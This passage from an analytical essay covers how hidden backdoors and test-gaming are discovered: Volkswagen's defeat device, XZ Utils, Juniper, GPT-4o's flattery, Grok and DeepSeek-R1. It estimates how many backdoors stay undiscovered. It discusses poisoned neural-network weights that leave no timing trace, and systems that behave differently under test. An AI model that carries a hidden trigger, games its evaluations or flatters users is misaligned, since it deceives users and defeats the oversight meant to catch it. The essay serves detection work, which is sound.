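| Grok, May 2025 | Answers on the wrong subject | Users | Within hours |
| GPT-4o | Constant flattery | Users | Within days |

Official testing exposed none of these cases. Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions tests, an accredited laboratory certified Juniper's software, and GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's evaluations. None of these tests measured the hidden behaviour, and Volkswagen's software contained the test's driving schedule.

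Comparison was more successful and often required no theory about what might be wrong. McVoy's nightly check would have caught any alteration, including one he could not understand. The West Virginia researchers did not need to see the engine software, and CrowdStrike did not look inside DeepSeek-R1, although it had to guess which subjects to try. A comparison works when there is something independent to compare with, such as a second copy of the code, a second setting for the same car or a second wording of the same request.

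Side effects revealed the backdoor in XZ Utils and helped expose the npm packages, as they had revealed Thompson's growing compiler decades earlier. Hidden code usually has to do some work before its trigger arrives, if only to check for the trigger, and this work takes time or causes errors. Luck plays a large part in whether anyone notices. If the XZ backdoor had searched memory more efficiently, Freund might have had no reason to investigate.

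Some hidden behaviour does not slow the software down. Juniper's software did the same calculations with the intruder's Q as with the original. The same is true of a backdoor in a neural network's weights, because the computer performs the same multiplications whatever the numbers are. To detect a poisoned model of the usual kind, people would therefore have to notice something in its answers, as they did with Grok, or in its weights and activations, rather than a delay like the slow login.

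Outsiders made most of the discoveries, and they needed access to the systems to do so. Freund could trace the fault because he had access to both the source code and the machine, and CrowdStrike could rule out an external filter because it had DeepSeek-R1's weights. No outsider noticed Juniper's altered constant, and customers had neither the source code nor a visible symptom to investigate.

### Only failed concealment is counted

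These cases are on record because the concealment failed. A list of discovered backdoors therefore says little about the ones that remain hidden. If N backdoors exist and people discover each with probability q, the expected number of known cases is

k = qN.

Nobody knows what fraction of backdoors people find (q), so five known cases could mean that 10 exist and people find half of them, or that 500 exist and people find one in a hundred.

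The known cases are also likely to be the more careless ones. If people found half of 100 careless backdoors and 1% of 100 careful ones, the record would contain 50 careless backdoors and one careful one. A reader of that record would conclude that 98% of backdoors are careless, when the true share is 50%. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the XZ case that a backdoor in widely used software causes a noticeable delay.

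The times until discovery have a similar bias. A backdoor planted in 2020 that takes ten years to find will not appear in any table until 2030, so the average for known cases is too short. The Volkswagen case shows that a secret shared within large companies can last seven years, but others could last longer.

People can be wrong about whether a flaw was deliberate. They might have recorded the Linux change as an ordinary bug if it had arrived through the normal route. They can also suspect a plot where there was only a mistake. Freedom to Tinker mentions a serious flaw that appeared in the Debian version of Linux in 2006. An earlier article on the site considered whether the NSA had planted it and concluded that it probably had not.

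### What the cases can show about frequency

The cases prove that each kind of attack has happened at least once. They cannot show how common each kind is, because nobody has counted the systems that people examined without finding anything.

Searching a defined group of systems is more informative than finding a single case. The detector appeared in 406 of 924 firmware images (44%), so it was not an isolated experiment. But the images came from Volkswagen's repair portal and from car enthusiasts, so 44% is not the share of all cars, or even of all Volkswagens, that had the detector.

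After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to University of Michigan LSA, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. Most of these were not proven cases of hidden intent. The manufacturers did not conceal the devices that reduced the emission controls, and claimed that legal exemptions covered them. But nearly every model behaved differently outside the test, and the number of known scandals had not shown how common this was. Strong incentives and a predictable test may make such behaviour common across an industry.

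Investigators could estimate the number of undiscovered backdoors by having two teams search the same software independently. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ backdoors, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ ÷ m.

If one team finds 10 backdoors and the other finds 8, including 4 that the first team also found, the estimated total is 20, although the teams have found only 14 together. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is too low if some backdoors are hard for both teams to find, as the best-hidden ones probably are.

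A random sample could at least set an upper limit on how common backdoors are, provided that the searchers' detection rate is known. Suppose they examine 1,000 randomly chosen programs and find no backdoor. If they detect 49% of backdoors, as the best model did in Quesma's tests, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of programs contain one. If they detect only 1% of carefully hidden backdoors, the same result is compatible with almost 30% of programs containing one of that kind.
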